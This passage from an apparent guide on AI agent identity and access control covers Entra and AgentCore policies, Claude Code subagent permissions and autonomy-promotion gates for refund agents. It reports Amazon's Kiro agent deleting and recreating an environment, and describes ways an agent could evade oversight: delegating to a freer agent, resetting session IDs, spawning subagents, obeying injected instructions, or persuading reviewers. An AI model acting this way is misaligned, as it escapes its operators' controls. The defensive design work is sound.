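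Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act on behalf of more than one person within a single task, and then one name in the token is not enough. The logs also become a record of the people the agent acts for. Flanagan worries that tracing delegated authority across services could let somebody piece together what a person was trying to do, including things they would rather an employer did not know.

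Finally, an agent can have its own user account, like a new employee's, with a login, a mailbox and a place in the staff directory. The log records that account, and its permissions apply. Some software accepts only user accounts, so the agent may need one to use it. But systems built for employees will treat the agent as an employee. If everyone in the customer service group can export the customer list, an agent in that group can too. An auditor may also mistake the agent's entries for an employee's unless the company marks the account.

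All three arrangements can support rules for individual agents, provided the agent's own identifier reaches the enforcement point.

### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Agents often have no identifier of their own. According to NIST, people commonly give agents their personal and work logins and run them on their own computers under their own accounts. This is the quickest way to get an agent working.

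Suppose a clerk named Maria lends her login to the new refund agent. The log then lists 400 refunds under her name, and nobody can tell which ones she issued herself. The retailer requires approval for every refund by a new agent, but the rule never applies because nothing in the requests shows that they came from an agent. Extending the rule to Maria's account would delay her own work too. Mistakes by either one count against the other, and the retailer cannot revoke the agent's access without locking Maria out.

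If the two refund agents share a key, the retailer must either treat both as new and disregard the established agent's 200 clean sessions, or treat both as established and let an untested agent pay refunds alone.

A disputed outage at Amazon suggests that an agent can bypass a rule written for it when it inherits a person's permissions. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. Kiro usually needs two people's approval before it deploys a change. But it had inherited elevated permissions from its operator,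 and a configuration error gave it broader access than intended, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026).

Amazon rejects much of this. In its published reply, it blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It says the event was extremely limited, affecting one service, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also says it received no customer inquiries about the event. It argues that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. The Decoder reports that several employees confirmed a second incident involving another Amazon tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

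In both versions, a role had too much access. Amazon is probably right that a person holding that role could have done the same damage. But if so, its access system treated an engineer and an agent with the engineer's permissions alike, so it could not have enforced a two-person rule for Kiro. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, a safeguard that does not depend on recognising the agent.

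### How an agent proves its identity

The simplest credential is a static API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request. NIST points out that a key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it, and that companies often leave keys readable in configuration files and logs.

A signed token is better. A central identity service writes the agent's name and an expiry time into the token and signs it with a private key. The gateway checks the signature against the matching public key, which shows that the identity service issued the token and nobody has altered it. A short expiry time, such as ten minutes, limits how long a thief can use a stolen token.

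Ten minutes is still long enough to pay many refunds. A technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession removes most of this risk by tying the token to a second private key, which the agent uses to sign each request but never sends. A copied token is therefore useless without the key. The stray token that the coding agent found at PocketOS would probably have been harmless with this technique, unless the key was stored beside it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

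All this leaves a gap at the start. Before it can issue a token, the identity service has to know that the program asking for one really is the refund agent. Giving the program a password would only create another secret to steal. Workload attestation avoids the password by checking the running program itself. The best-known framework for this is SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to software, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. It works roughly as follows:

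1. The retailer registers a description of the refund agent, such as the software image it runs from and the system account it runs under, and assigns a name to it.
2. An instance starts and asks the SPIRE component on the same machine for an identity. It presents no secret.
3. SPIRE asks the operating system, or the platform that manages the instances, which program is making the request and where it came from.
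4. If the answers match the registered description, SPIRE issues a signed document with the agent's name. By default the document expires within an hour, and SPIRE renews it while the program runs.
5. The instance shows the document to the gateway, which verifies it and can then look up the agent's status or session count.

All 500 instances match the description the retailer registers, so they receive the same name unless the retailer adds something to tell them apart. The software image may also leave out parts of what makes up a version. If the prompt sits in a database that staff can edit, or the model runs on a vendor's servers, attestation can succeed even after the agent's behaviour has changed. To tie an identity to a fixed version, the retailer would need to put the prompt and the list of tools inside the image and use a vendor that lets it name an exact model.

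Even perfect proof of identity establishes only that a request came from a known program, and perhaps that nobody has tampered with the program. It does not establish why the program made the request or whether the request is sensible. If a customer hides instructions in a complaint and the established agent follows them, the resulting request still has a valid signature and a fresh token, and it still comes from the right software image. Flanagan writes that knowing which software is asking reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow the request. The agents that Malik and colleagues studied regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned scope, without needing forged credentials, because the models hallucinated capabilities they did not have.

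### What Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST recommend

The main sources of advice on agent identity agree that each agent should have its own. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) calls for "cryptographically rooted" identities, which excludes shared passwords, and for permissions limited to each task. Its eight-phase plan covers identity, access, sandboxing, checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, and memory protection. Anthropic also warns that traditional access controls will not stop an agent from misusing its legitimate permissions.

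The guide sorts its measures into three tiers (Foundation, Advanced and Optimized) based on the organisation's maturity and risk tolerance, not on any one agent's record.

In February, OpenAI (2026) launched Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage agents. Each agent, including any the customer built or bought elsewhere, has its own identity, explicit permissions and guardrails. OpenAI models the platform on how companies manage staff, who go through onboarding, learn from feedback and receive access to the systems they need. Frontier's tools for evaluating agents' work could supply a track record, but the launch announcement does not connect those evaluations to permissions. A customer that wanted to give agents more freedom after good results would have to set that up itself.

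Frontier's agents also build up memories from past work, which OpenAI expects to improve their performance. This complicates the idea of a fixed version. Two instances with the same model, prompt and tools could behave differently after a month because they remember different complaints. The retailer would then need to treat the memory as part of the version, or at least have every instance share the same memory.

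NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products, collected comments on the paper by Booth and colleagues until April 2026. The paper proposes a demonstration project and, eventually, a practice guide with details companies can copy. The standards it lists to try include SPIFFE, OAuth and SCIM, which is used to create, update and revoke identities across systems.

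*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration as planned. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post, had come out two weeks earlier. The NCCoE's project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. (The title now has "SI" where the concept paper had "AI".) A retailer that wants to act now therefore has established standards to build on, but no finished NIST guide on how to combine them for agents.

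### When one agent calls another

Suppose the established refund agent suspects fraud and asks a second agent to check the customer's history. The refund agent can pay up to $500, read orders and email customers. The fraud checker only needs to read one customer's orders, so the refund agent should pass on only that permission. In OAuth, it can exchange its own token for a narrower one. If the fraud checker then asks a third agent to verify an address, it can pass on at most the permissions it received.

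Authority can therefore only shrink along the chain. The second agent gets the access the first agent passed on, minus anything the second agent's own limits rule out. NIST notes that newer specifications, such as Transaction Tokens, are exploring how to carry this information through a chain of people and agents.

If the second agent uses its own authority instead, the first can bypass its oversight rule. The new refund agent needs a clerk's approval for every payment, but it could forward a complaint to the established agent, which pays small refunds alone. If the gateway receives only the established agent's name, the refund goes through without a clerk's approval. To prevent this, each request should carry the identity of every agent in the chain, and the gateway should apply the strictest rule that covers any of them. The refund would then wait for a clerk's approval, whichever agent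 made the payment.

A company may still want an agent to call something more powerful than itself. In the system of Malik and colleagues, an agent that finds a fault cannot repair it, but it can start a "playbook" that can. A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. This is reasonable because the agent chooses only whether to start the playbook, not what the playbook does.

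An agent with limited permissions can still influence what other agents do. A fraud checker that can only read orders may report that a false claim is genuine, and the refund agent may pay it as a result. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their rules, which apply agent by agent, do not fully deal with one agent's output feeding another. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe the risk in a chain from A to B to C. If each agent carries out any instruction that does not break a firm rule, a small misunderstanding at the start can pass down the whole chain unquestioned. They want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous and to challenge it or ask a person.

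Tomašev and colleagues also treat delegation as transferring both authority and responsibility. The retailer therefore has to decide which agent's record a mistake belongs on. If the fraud checker gave a wrong answer, counting the error only against the refund agent would penalize the wrong agent. But if only the fraud checker's record shows the error, the retailer would overlook a refund agent that accepts information without checking it. Logging the error against both, with the cause, seems the best compromise.

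### Starting again under a new name

A bad record deters cheating only if the cheater can't escape it by changing names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem in online communities. Many players meet repeatedly in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Players can see a partner's past behaviour, but only under the partner's current name, and a new name costs nothing.

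A player who cheats can drop the old name and return as a newcomer. Since nobody can tell a returning cheat from an honest beginner, a community that welcomes newcomers also rewards people who cheat and come back. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players treat them badly until they build a good record. Most players then lose more by starting again than they gain from cheating once.

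This is hard on honest newcomers, and Friedman and Resnick proved that the hardship is largely unavoidable. When players can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Avoiding this requires changing the rules about names. An entry fee makes new names expensive, but it shuts out honest players who have little to gain from taking part. Alternatively, each person could receive one free name that they can never replace.

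The retailer could create the same problem by accident. Suppose it reviews a new agent's first 60 refunds, but reviews an agent's next 360 after a serious mistake. The team that runs a demoted agent could register it again under a new name and avoid 300 reviews, which would cost $600 at $2 each. As long as teams can do this, the retailer should treat a new agent no better than the worst agent it still allows to run.

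Unlike an open community, the retailer registers all its agents, so an agent cannot obtain a name without the company's help. The registry can record which earlier agent each new one replaces, which template it came from and which team owns it, so an agent's record can follow it through a change of name. The record can also follow the owner, so a team whose last three agents all went wrong would have trouble presenting the fourth as a fresh start. Surace, whom Enterprise Security Tech quotes on recent government guidance, wants every agent to have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can reach.

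With such a registry, Friedman and Resnick's result applies only weakly inside one company. New agents in the retailer's system should still start with little freedom, but because they have no clean runs yet, not because they might be known cheats under new names, as newcomers to an open community might be. Good evidence from tests or from a closely related agent could reasonably shorten their probation.

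The incentives also differ, because Friedman and Resnick's players change names for gain, whereas most resets inside a company are probably innocent. Somebody renames a project, moves it to another cloud or deploys a new version, and the record is lost. If every subagent starts with no record and more freedom than its parent, an agent that can create subagents could get around a demotion by creating one to do the work, even without any plan to deceive anyone. A subagent should therefore start with no more freedom than the agent that created it.

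The result applies much more strongly to agents from outside, such as a customer's shopping agent that files its own refund claims. The retailer does not register these agents, and a customer whose agent has a history of false claims may be able to replace it in minutes. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of NIST's initial project. Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable names would help, but if every shop recognised the same permanent name, shops could also share information about a customer, which is the kind of tracking Flanagan fears. Friedman and Resnick proposed using encryption to issue such names without revealing who holds them. Until agents commonly use something similar, the retailer has good reason to review refund claims from unfamiliar outside agents, even if they are polite and well documented.

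## Writing identity and maturity into an access policy

Once the retailer can tell its two refund agents apart, it can write different rules for each. An identity service such as Microsoft Entra can enforce the rules by blocking an agent from the payment system entirely, or a gateway in front of the payment tool, such as the one in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, can check each refund. In both cases, someone must first label each agent with its deployment maturity.

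### Blocking every agent without the right label

Entra's access rules belong to a feature called Conditional Access. To use a system that Entra protects, an agent must first request an access token for that system. Entra evaluates the rules, which Microsoft describes as if-then statements, before it issues the token, and it issues none if a rule blocks the agent.

The retailer starts by registering both refund agents in Entra, where every agent identity comes from a blueprint that defines its configuration. Microsoft requires each agent to have a sponsor, a person or group who decides when the business no longer needs the agent. It also recommends a separate owner to handle technical problems. Registration alone doesn't restrict what the agents can access, because Entra grants every token request from an agent unless a policy blocks it.

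Next come the labels, which Entra calls custom security attributes. Microsoft's *Create Custom Security Attributes for Agent and Resource Classification* uses an attribute named AgentApprovalStatus, with the values New, In_Review, HR_Approved, Finance_Approved and IT_Approved. The first two values describe a stage of deployment, while the others name the department that has approved the agent. The retailer labels its new agent New and its established agent Finance_Approved. (What an agent should have to do to earn the second label is a separate question.)

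The systems need labels too. In the same example, each resource has a Department label, which can be Finance, HR, IT, Marketing or Sales. Microsoft advises companies to design the two sets of labels together, because a policy cannot match one set to the other if they divide the company differently. The retailer labels its payment system Finance.

It can then write the rule, which has four settings:

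1. Include all agent identities.
2. Exclude those whose AgentApprovalStatus contains Finance_Approved.
3. Apply the rule to resources whose Department is Finance.
4. Block access.

Writing the policy as a block on all agents, with exceptions for approved ones, keeps out any agent that nobody has labelled. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* includes an example that instead blocks agents whose Data Sensitivity label is Confidential, so an agent with no label gets in.

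The third setting is easy to get wrong. Microsoft's walk-through applies its rule to all resources and exempts only agents marked HR_Approved. If the retailer copied this rule, it would block the established refund agent from the payment system but would not stop an HR agent from requesting a token for that system. If the retailer also added a matching rule for Finance, every agent would need both labels to reach anything. Each rule should therefore cover one department's systems, as Microsoft's *Deploy Attribute-Based Conditional Access Policies for Agents* describes.

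The retailer first runs the rule in report-only mode, where Entra records the requests the rule would have blocked but lets them through. Microsoft recommends checking the result against the sign-in logs, filtered to show agents. The trial will probably reveal an agent that the retailer forgot to label, perhaps one that runs only at the end of the month, so the trial should include a month-end. The retailer then labels the agents it missed and switches the rule to On.

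### Choosing agents by name, label or blueprint

The retailer could instead exclude the established agent by name, which is simpler than setting up labels when there are two refund agents. With 200 agents, the retailer would have to edit the policy every time it approved or retired one. Microsoft advises keeping this method for exceptions.

A rule can also target a blueprint and so cover every agent built from it, including future ones. This works for rules about a kind of agent, such as a ban on everything built from an experimental design, but not for rules about maturity. If both refund agents come from one blueprint and the retailer exempts that blueprint, the exemption also covers the agent it deployed yesterday and any it deploys later.

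Labels avoid the problem because each agent has its own. They can also be simple, such as the Environment label Microsoft suggests, which lets a rule keep non-production agents away from production systems. The label is a crude measure of maturity, but people are unlikely to disagree about which value to give an agent.

### Who may change a label

Once the rule is on, anyone who can edit the new agent's label can let it into the payment system. In Entra, an Attribute Definition Administrator decides which labels and values exist, and an Attribute Assignment Administrator attaches them to agents. According to Microsoft, even a Global Administrator can't do either by default. The retailer can also limit a role to one set of labels, so a finance manager could approve agents without being able to change unrelated labels. Entra records every change in a separate audit log.

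The separation has gaps. A Privileged Role Administrator can assign the label roles to others, and presumably to themselves. When a role covers only one set of attributes, Entra supports permanent assignment but not temporary assignment that a person activates when needed, so the finance manager could promote agents at any time. At the least, the team that builds the refund agents should not hold the role, for the same reason that employees do not approve their own expenses.

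### What Conditional Access leaves unchecked

Entra evaluates its policies when it issues or refreshes a token, not each time the agent uses one. If the established agent receives a one-hour token at 9:00 and a manager removes its Finance_Approved label at 9:05, the agent may still be able to pay refunds until 10:00. Some systems support Continuous Access Evaluation, which can cut off access in near real time, but only after specific events.

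The token also covers the whole payment system, so Conditional Access cannot distinguish a $30 refund from a $3,000 one. It also cannot send a refund to a clerk. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* lists blocking as the only control for an agent that uses its own identity, since an agent cannot complete the extra verification that Entra might require from a person. The only other signal such a policy can use is Entra's estimate of the risk that an attacker has compromised the agent.

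The retailer can partly work around this by splitting the job between two tools, one that proposes a refund to a clerk and one that pays it. If the retailer registers them as separate resources, it can let the new agent use the proposal tool and reserve the payment tool for agents marked Finance_Approved.

On-behalf-of access is a larger gap because the person is the subject of the token. If a clerk asks the new agent to settle a complaint, Entra applies the clerk's policies and doesn't check the agent's label. The retailer could instead let only a few testers open the new agent's application until finance approves the agent.

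Conditional Access does not cover calls made with API keys. If the payment company issues its own keys, an agent with a key can call the company's API without requesting a token from Entra. The policies also do not apply when a basic protection setting called "security defaults" is turned on in Entra.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about agents that have their own user accounts, because the feature has changed. The older instructions describe a single setting that covers all such accounts. Under the newer ones, a company can choose accounts individually or by label, but not by group membership, and can require a managed device or an approved network instead of blocking the account outright. Both the targeting and these controls are still partly in preview.

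In every version, a rule for agent identities does not cover the linked user accounts, and neither does a rule for people. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, notes that this holds even for rules aimed at particular groups or roles. If the new refund agent has a user account, the retailer therefore needs a second label and a second rule. Otherwise, an agent blocked from the payment system under its own identity could still reach it through its user account.

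Conditional Access is more useful against an agent that tries to get around its own limits by calling an agent with more freedom. Microsoft lets a company treat agents as resources that other agents need permission to call. The retailer could block the new agent from calling the established one, so that it can't avoid a clerk by passing on a complaint.

### Checking each refund at a gateway

AgentCore's gateway combines each tool call with the caller's token and evaluates the company's policies. AWS's *Policy Overview* breaks a policy into four parts:

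- **Principal:** the caller, which the gateway identifies from the token.
- **Action:** the tool the caller wants to use.
- **Resource:** the gateway that provides the tool.
- **Condition:** anything else that has to be true, such as a refund amount below a limit.

AgentCore's policy engine blocks by default, so if the retailer forgets to write a rule for a new tool, the agent cannot use it and somebody soon complains. Entra allows access by default, so a forgotten rule there lets the agent in, probably without anyone noticing.

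Forbid rules override permits, so a later permit can't remove an existing limit. For example, the finance department might forbid refunds above $500, and six months later the support team might permit callers with an "admin" role to use every tool. If the newest rule took priority, the support team would remove the refund limit without knowing it existed. Because the forbid rule takes priority, finance can rely on its limit without reading the other policies in the engine, which can hold up to 1,000. The drawback is that no other team can add an exception, so a manager who needs to refund a customer $600 has to get finance to change its rule.

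A policy can treat the two refund agents differently only if their labels reach the gateway. If the agents sign in with OAuth, AgentCore turns the claims in each token into tags that a policy can test, so the retailer's identity service can add a "maturity" claim with the value "new" or "tested". AWS does not support tags for callers that use its own IAM credentials, so if the agents used those, the retailer would have to give new and tested agents different roles and write rules that match the role's name.

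A label inside a token can be out of date, just as a label in Entra can. If the retailer demotes an agent, the gateway will keep reading "tested" until the old token expires. Short-lived tokens reduce the delay.

### A policy for the two refund agents

The following policy lets a tested agent pay refunds of up to $500 and requires a new agent to get approval for every refund. It assumes the retailer has built a second tool, ask_clerk, which sends a proposed refund to a clerk and returns the clerk's decision.

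```
// 1. No agent may pay more than $500.
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<refund gateway>"
)
when { context.input.amount > 500 };

// 2. A tested agent may pay refunds alone.
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<refund gateway>"
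)
when {
  principal.hasTag("maturity") &&
  principal.getTag("maturity") == "tested"
};

// 3. A new agent may pay a refund that a clerk has approved.
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<refund gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("maturity") &&
  principal.getTag("maturity") == "new"
}
when temporal {
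  !AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.orderId: context.input.orderId
  }
  since within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"ApprovalTarget___ask_clerk"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
};

// 4. Any agent may ask a clerk.
permit(
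  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ApprovalTarget___ask_clerk",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<refund gateway>"
);
```

The last part of rule 3 requires that a clerk has approved this amount for this order within the past hour, and that no refund on the order has gone through since. It adapts a pattern for single-use approvals from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*. If the rule required only the approval, the agent could pay the same refund repeatedly until the hour ran out. Without rule 4, the new agent could never obtain an approval.

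The policy should give these results:

| Agent's label | Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| tested | $500 | Allow | Rule 2 permits it |
| tested | $501 | Block | Rule 1 forbids it |
| new | $40, no approval | Block | No rule permits it |
| new | $40, clerk approved $40 | Allow | Rule 3 permits it |
| new | The same $40 again | Block | The agent has used the approval |
| none | $40 | Block | No rule permits it |

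The first row is worth testing separately because limits are easy to misstate. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less", but the code beneath it permits only amounts under 500, so it would deny a refund of exactly $500.

AgentCore also has a report-only mode, LOG_ONLY, in which the gateway records its decisions without enforcing them. The retailer can use it to try all six requests on dummy orders. The new agent could still pay an unapproved refund during the trial, so the clerk should continue the existing review until the retailer switches the engine to ENFORCE.

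### Conditions on session history and guardrail scores

Cedar evaluates each request without considering what happened before. Rule 3 depends on an earlier approval, so it must be written in Dogwood, a language that AWS built on Cedar to cover sequences of actions. A company can keep its existing Cedar policies because every valid Cedar policy is also valid in Dogwood.

In AgentCore, a Dogwood condition covers only the current session and looks back at most 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. It cannot count the established agent's 200 clean sessions, so the retailer has to assess that record elsewhere and pass the result to the gateway as a label.

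AWS also warns that the caller supplies the session ID, so an agent that controls its own ID can start a new session with an empty history. Under rule 3 this does no harm, because a new session contains no approvals and the gateway blocks the refund. But an agent that has used up a $1,000 session budget could open another session and receive another $1,000. A session spending limit works only if software outside the agent's control assigns the ID.

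Simultaneous calls cause another problem. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at once against a $5,000 limit. If the policy adds up only completed transfers, it allows all three, because none has finished when the gateway checks the others. Adding up requested transfers instead blocks the third.

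Rule 3 has the same weakness because it checks for completed refunds. Simply checking for requested refunds instead would block every refund, because the check would also find the current request. The payment system should therefore reject a second refund on the same order, even if the gateway allows it.

AWS's automated reasoning tools can mathematically analyse a set of plain Cedar policies, but InfoQ reports that they can't do this for a set with session history conditions. By adding rule 3, the retailer therefore loses a formal check of the whole policy, including the $500 limit, and has to rely more on tests like those in the table.

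Since June 2026, policies can also use guardrails, which are automated checks on the content of a call. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) lists prompt injection and exposure of sensitive data among the things they check for. A rule could block a refund when the guardrail's score for a suspected attack exceeds a threshold, which the retailer could set lower for the new agent than for the established one. The gateway applies the threshold consistently, but the score is an estimate and can be wrong even when the agent is correctly identified.

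A company can use both products. Microsoft publishes a guide to securing Bedrock agents with Entra identities. The retailer could use Entra to keep unapproved agents out of its finance systems and AgentCore to control which refunds approved agents may pay.

### Rules for subagents in Claude Code

Coding tools apply similar rules on a smaller scale. Claude Code can pass part of a job to a subagent, a helper with its own instructions. Anthropic's documentation explains that a team defines each subagent in a text file, whose header can list the tools it may use. If the retailer wanted to try out a new subagent on its refund software, it could begin with this header:

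```
---
name: refund-code-reviewer
description: Reviews changes to the refund service
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
---
```

These three tools read and search files, so the subagent can comment on code but cannot change it or run commands. If its reviews prove reliable, the team could add the Edit tool and keep the "default" permission mode, in which a person approves each edit. Switching later to "acceptEdits" would approve file edits automatically.

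A team can also restrict how a subagent uses a tool without taking the tool away, by attaching a hook, a script that runs before a tool call and can block it. In Anthropic's example, a subagent may query a database, but a hook rejects any command that would alter the data.

Two features can give a subagent more freedom than the team intended. If the header omits the list of tools, the subagent inherits the main conversation's tools, so deleting one line can let a read-only subagent make edits. If the user bypasses permission checks in the main session, that setting overrides a stricter mode in the subagent's file.

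The header has no field for a track record, so a subagent's maturity is whatever the team decided when it last edited the file. Anyone who can change the file can promote the subagent. That may include a coding agent working in the same folder, so a person should review every change to these files.

### How these policies go wrong

Labels become outdated because changing an agent does not change its label. If the retailer rewrites the established agent's prompt on Thursday, the label still reads Finance_Approved on Friday. The retailer can find agents with outdated labels by comparing the date of each agent's last deployment with the date of its last label change, which Entra's audit log records.

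Demotion can also fail, less obviously, when an agent keeps its old approval value. In Microsoft's walk-through, AgentApprovalStatus can hold several values at once, and the rule tests only whether the approved value is among them. If a manager responds to a bad refund by adding In_Review, the agent keeps its access until someone also removes Finance_Approved. Any agent with both values needs attention.

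Exceptions tend to stay in a policy after they are no longer needed. During the January rush, an engineer might exclude the new agent from the policy by name so that it can clear a backlog, then forget to remove the exclusion. Because the exclusion is recorded in the policy and not with the agent's label, a manager who looks up the agent sees the label New and assumes that Entra is blocking it. The sign-in logs, however, show an agent without the Finance_Approved label obtaining tokens for the payment system.

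In AgentCore, the forgotten exception is more likely to be an old permit. The retailer may have copied the sample policy that lets any caller with the role "refund-agent" pay refunds below 200. If that policy is still active, the new agent can pay $150 without a clerk's approval, because one matching permit is enough and nothing forbids the payment. The retailer could catch this by having the new agent request a small, unapproved refund on a dummy order every week. If the refund goes through, an old permit is still active.

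Microsoft also warns that a disabled agent keeps its permissions, so anyone who re-enables it restores them all without a new approval. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a preview feature that disables agents after 90 days of inactivity and deletes them after 455, which leaves about a year when somebody could re-enable them. A list of disabled agents that still have permissions would show the retailer what to clean up.

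Agents that nobody registered are harder to find, because they may leave no trace in Entra or at the gateway. The retailer has to look for them in the records of the systems they use. If the payment system's ledger shows 10,000 automated refunds in a week and the gateway logged only 9,700, the other 300 bypassed the gateway, perhaps with an API key. The retailer can trace the key and either register the agent behind it or cancel the key.

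Access can also grow through a series of reasonable fixes. A denial stops somebody's work, and widening the rule is the quickest way to restart it. After a year, the new agent may have permission to use most of the company's tools. The signs are policy edits that follow denials within hours, conditions that disappear from rules, and agents that have collected approvals from HR, Finance and IT. A falling number of denials could mean that the agents have improved or that the rules no longer stop much.

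Blueprints can spread the problem, because a permission that an engineer adds to a blueprint for one agent may pass to every agent built from it. For this reason, Microsoft recommends regularly auditing blueprints' permissions. The retailer could also require anyone who widens a rule to attach the denied call and permit only what that call needed. If the new agent fails because it cannot look up a delivery date, it needs access to the delivery tool, but its refund rule can stay the same.

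## Setting autonomy levels and the tests for promotion

The retailer's policy lets an agent labelled "tested" pay refunds alone, so somebody has to decide when the new agent qualifies for that label. Most published promotion schemes start an agent on reading or proposing and only later let it act alone. The schemes differ in the evidence they require for promotion, and several measure something other than whether the agent's decisions were right.

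### From intern to principal

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, names its four levels after jobs:

| Level | What the agent does | What people do | Minimum stay before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Reads data and reports on it | Watch continuously | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommends actions and carries out the approved ones | Approve every action | 4 weeks |
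| Senior | Carries out certain kinds of action, then notifies someone | Read the notifications and step in if necessary | 8 weeks |
| Principal | Works alone within its domain and escalates unusual cases | Set the strategy | None |

The new refund agent works as a Junior because a clerk approves every refund. The established agent would be a Senior if it paid small refunds on its own, and the framework lists refund processing "within limits" as Senior work. An agent could reach Senior six weeks after its first deployment and Principal after 14 weeks.

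Promotion under this scheme reduces oversight and also expands what an agent may do. A Senior needs fewer approvals than a Junior, but it may also use credentials and coordinate with other agents, and a Principal may ask for temporary extra privileges. This is because the framework matches its levels to the four categories in AWS's matrix and treats them as successive stages. The retailer can avoid giving the refund agent unneeded access by keeping its tools and $500 ceiling the same at every level.

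### Five gates for each promotion

An agent must pass five gates to move up:

- **Performance:** the minimum stay, plus accuracy above 95% to become a Senior and above 99% to become a Principal. The agent must also be available at least 99% of the time, and more at higher levels.
- **Security validation:** a vulnerability assessment and a configuration audit every time. Penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, starts with promotion to Senior. Adversarial testing applies only to promotion to Principal.
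- **Business value:** agreed measures of success and a baseline, with a calculation of the return on investment from Senior upwards.
- **Incident record:** no critical incidents at the current level.
- **Governance sign-off:** approval from the technical and business owners. The security team joins them for Senior and Principal, and a risk committee for Principal.

At 200 refunds a day, an agent with 95% accuracy makes ten mistakes daily, and one with 99% makes two. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a mistake costs. Under the retailer's review formula, reviews can stop at 95% accuracy if an error costs $50, and at 99% if it costs $250. For changes to suppliers' bank details, where an error could cost $50,000, a Principal with 99% accuracy would make 200 times as many mistakes as the formula allows. The framework recommends limits on transaction size, but it applies the same two percentages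 to every kind of work.

The minimum stays have a similar weakness, because a week can contain any number of actions. In four weeks, an agent that recommends 200 refunds a day produces 5,600 results. One that makes a single recommendation each working day produces 20, and even if all 20 are right, its true error rate could be as high as 14%. Low volume also weakens the test for critical incidents. An agent that makes a severe error once in 2,900 runs would probably make about four during eight weeks at 200 runs a day. At ten runs a day, it has an 82% chance of making none and passing the gate.

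A minimum time at each level is still useful because it lets slow problems, such as fraud, surface and exposes the agent to events like the end of a month. The retailer should also set a minimum number of runs.

For a refund agent, the most worrying part is how late the adversarial test comes. A Senior refund agent pays out money in response to text from strangers, yet the framework doesn't require anyone to have tested it with hidden instructions first. The framework does require prompt injection filters, but a filter can miss an attack, and only a test would show whether the agent then obeys the hidden instructions. The retailer should run adversarial tests before the first promotion that removes the clerk.

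### Acceptance is not accuracy

The framework defines its 95% figure in two ways. The description of the Junior level defines it as the share of recommendations that people accept, while the table of gates lists it as accuracy. Acceptance can be much higher than accuracy when reviewers miss errors. Suppose an agent gets 20% of its refunds wrong and the clerk notices one error in five. The clerk rejects 4% of the refunds and accepts 96%, so the agent qualifies for promotion under the first definition even though its accuracy is 80%.

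Feng and colleagues suggest that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. Under an acceptance threshold, that agent would gain more autonomy by being persuasive.

The framework's main evidence is a story about one healthcare IT team, which the Cloud Security Alliance does not name. After a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many privileges, the team deployed an agent as an Intern for two weeks and then promoted it to Junior. People approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The story ends before the agent had done anything without approval, so it shows that a team can follow the first two steps but is no evidence about the later ones. The story also comes from the framework's promoters, who refer readers to a company called MassiveScale.AI for training and certification.

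A medical pilot in Utah provides better evidence, and it shows how much an agent's measured performance depends on who judges it. The state allows Doctronic's AI system to process prescription renewal requests for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of them found the renewal appropriate.

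At a 95% threshold, the system would fail if only the first physician's opinion counted and pass if the second opinion counted too. The second opinion can only raise the figure, because it applies only to renewals the first physician questioned. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent review.

Utah's gates count cases instead of weeks. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, a physician checks renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy, and physicians review the decisions for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. (Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample.)

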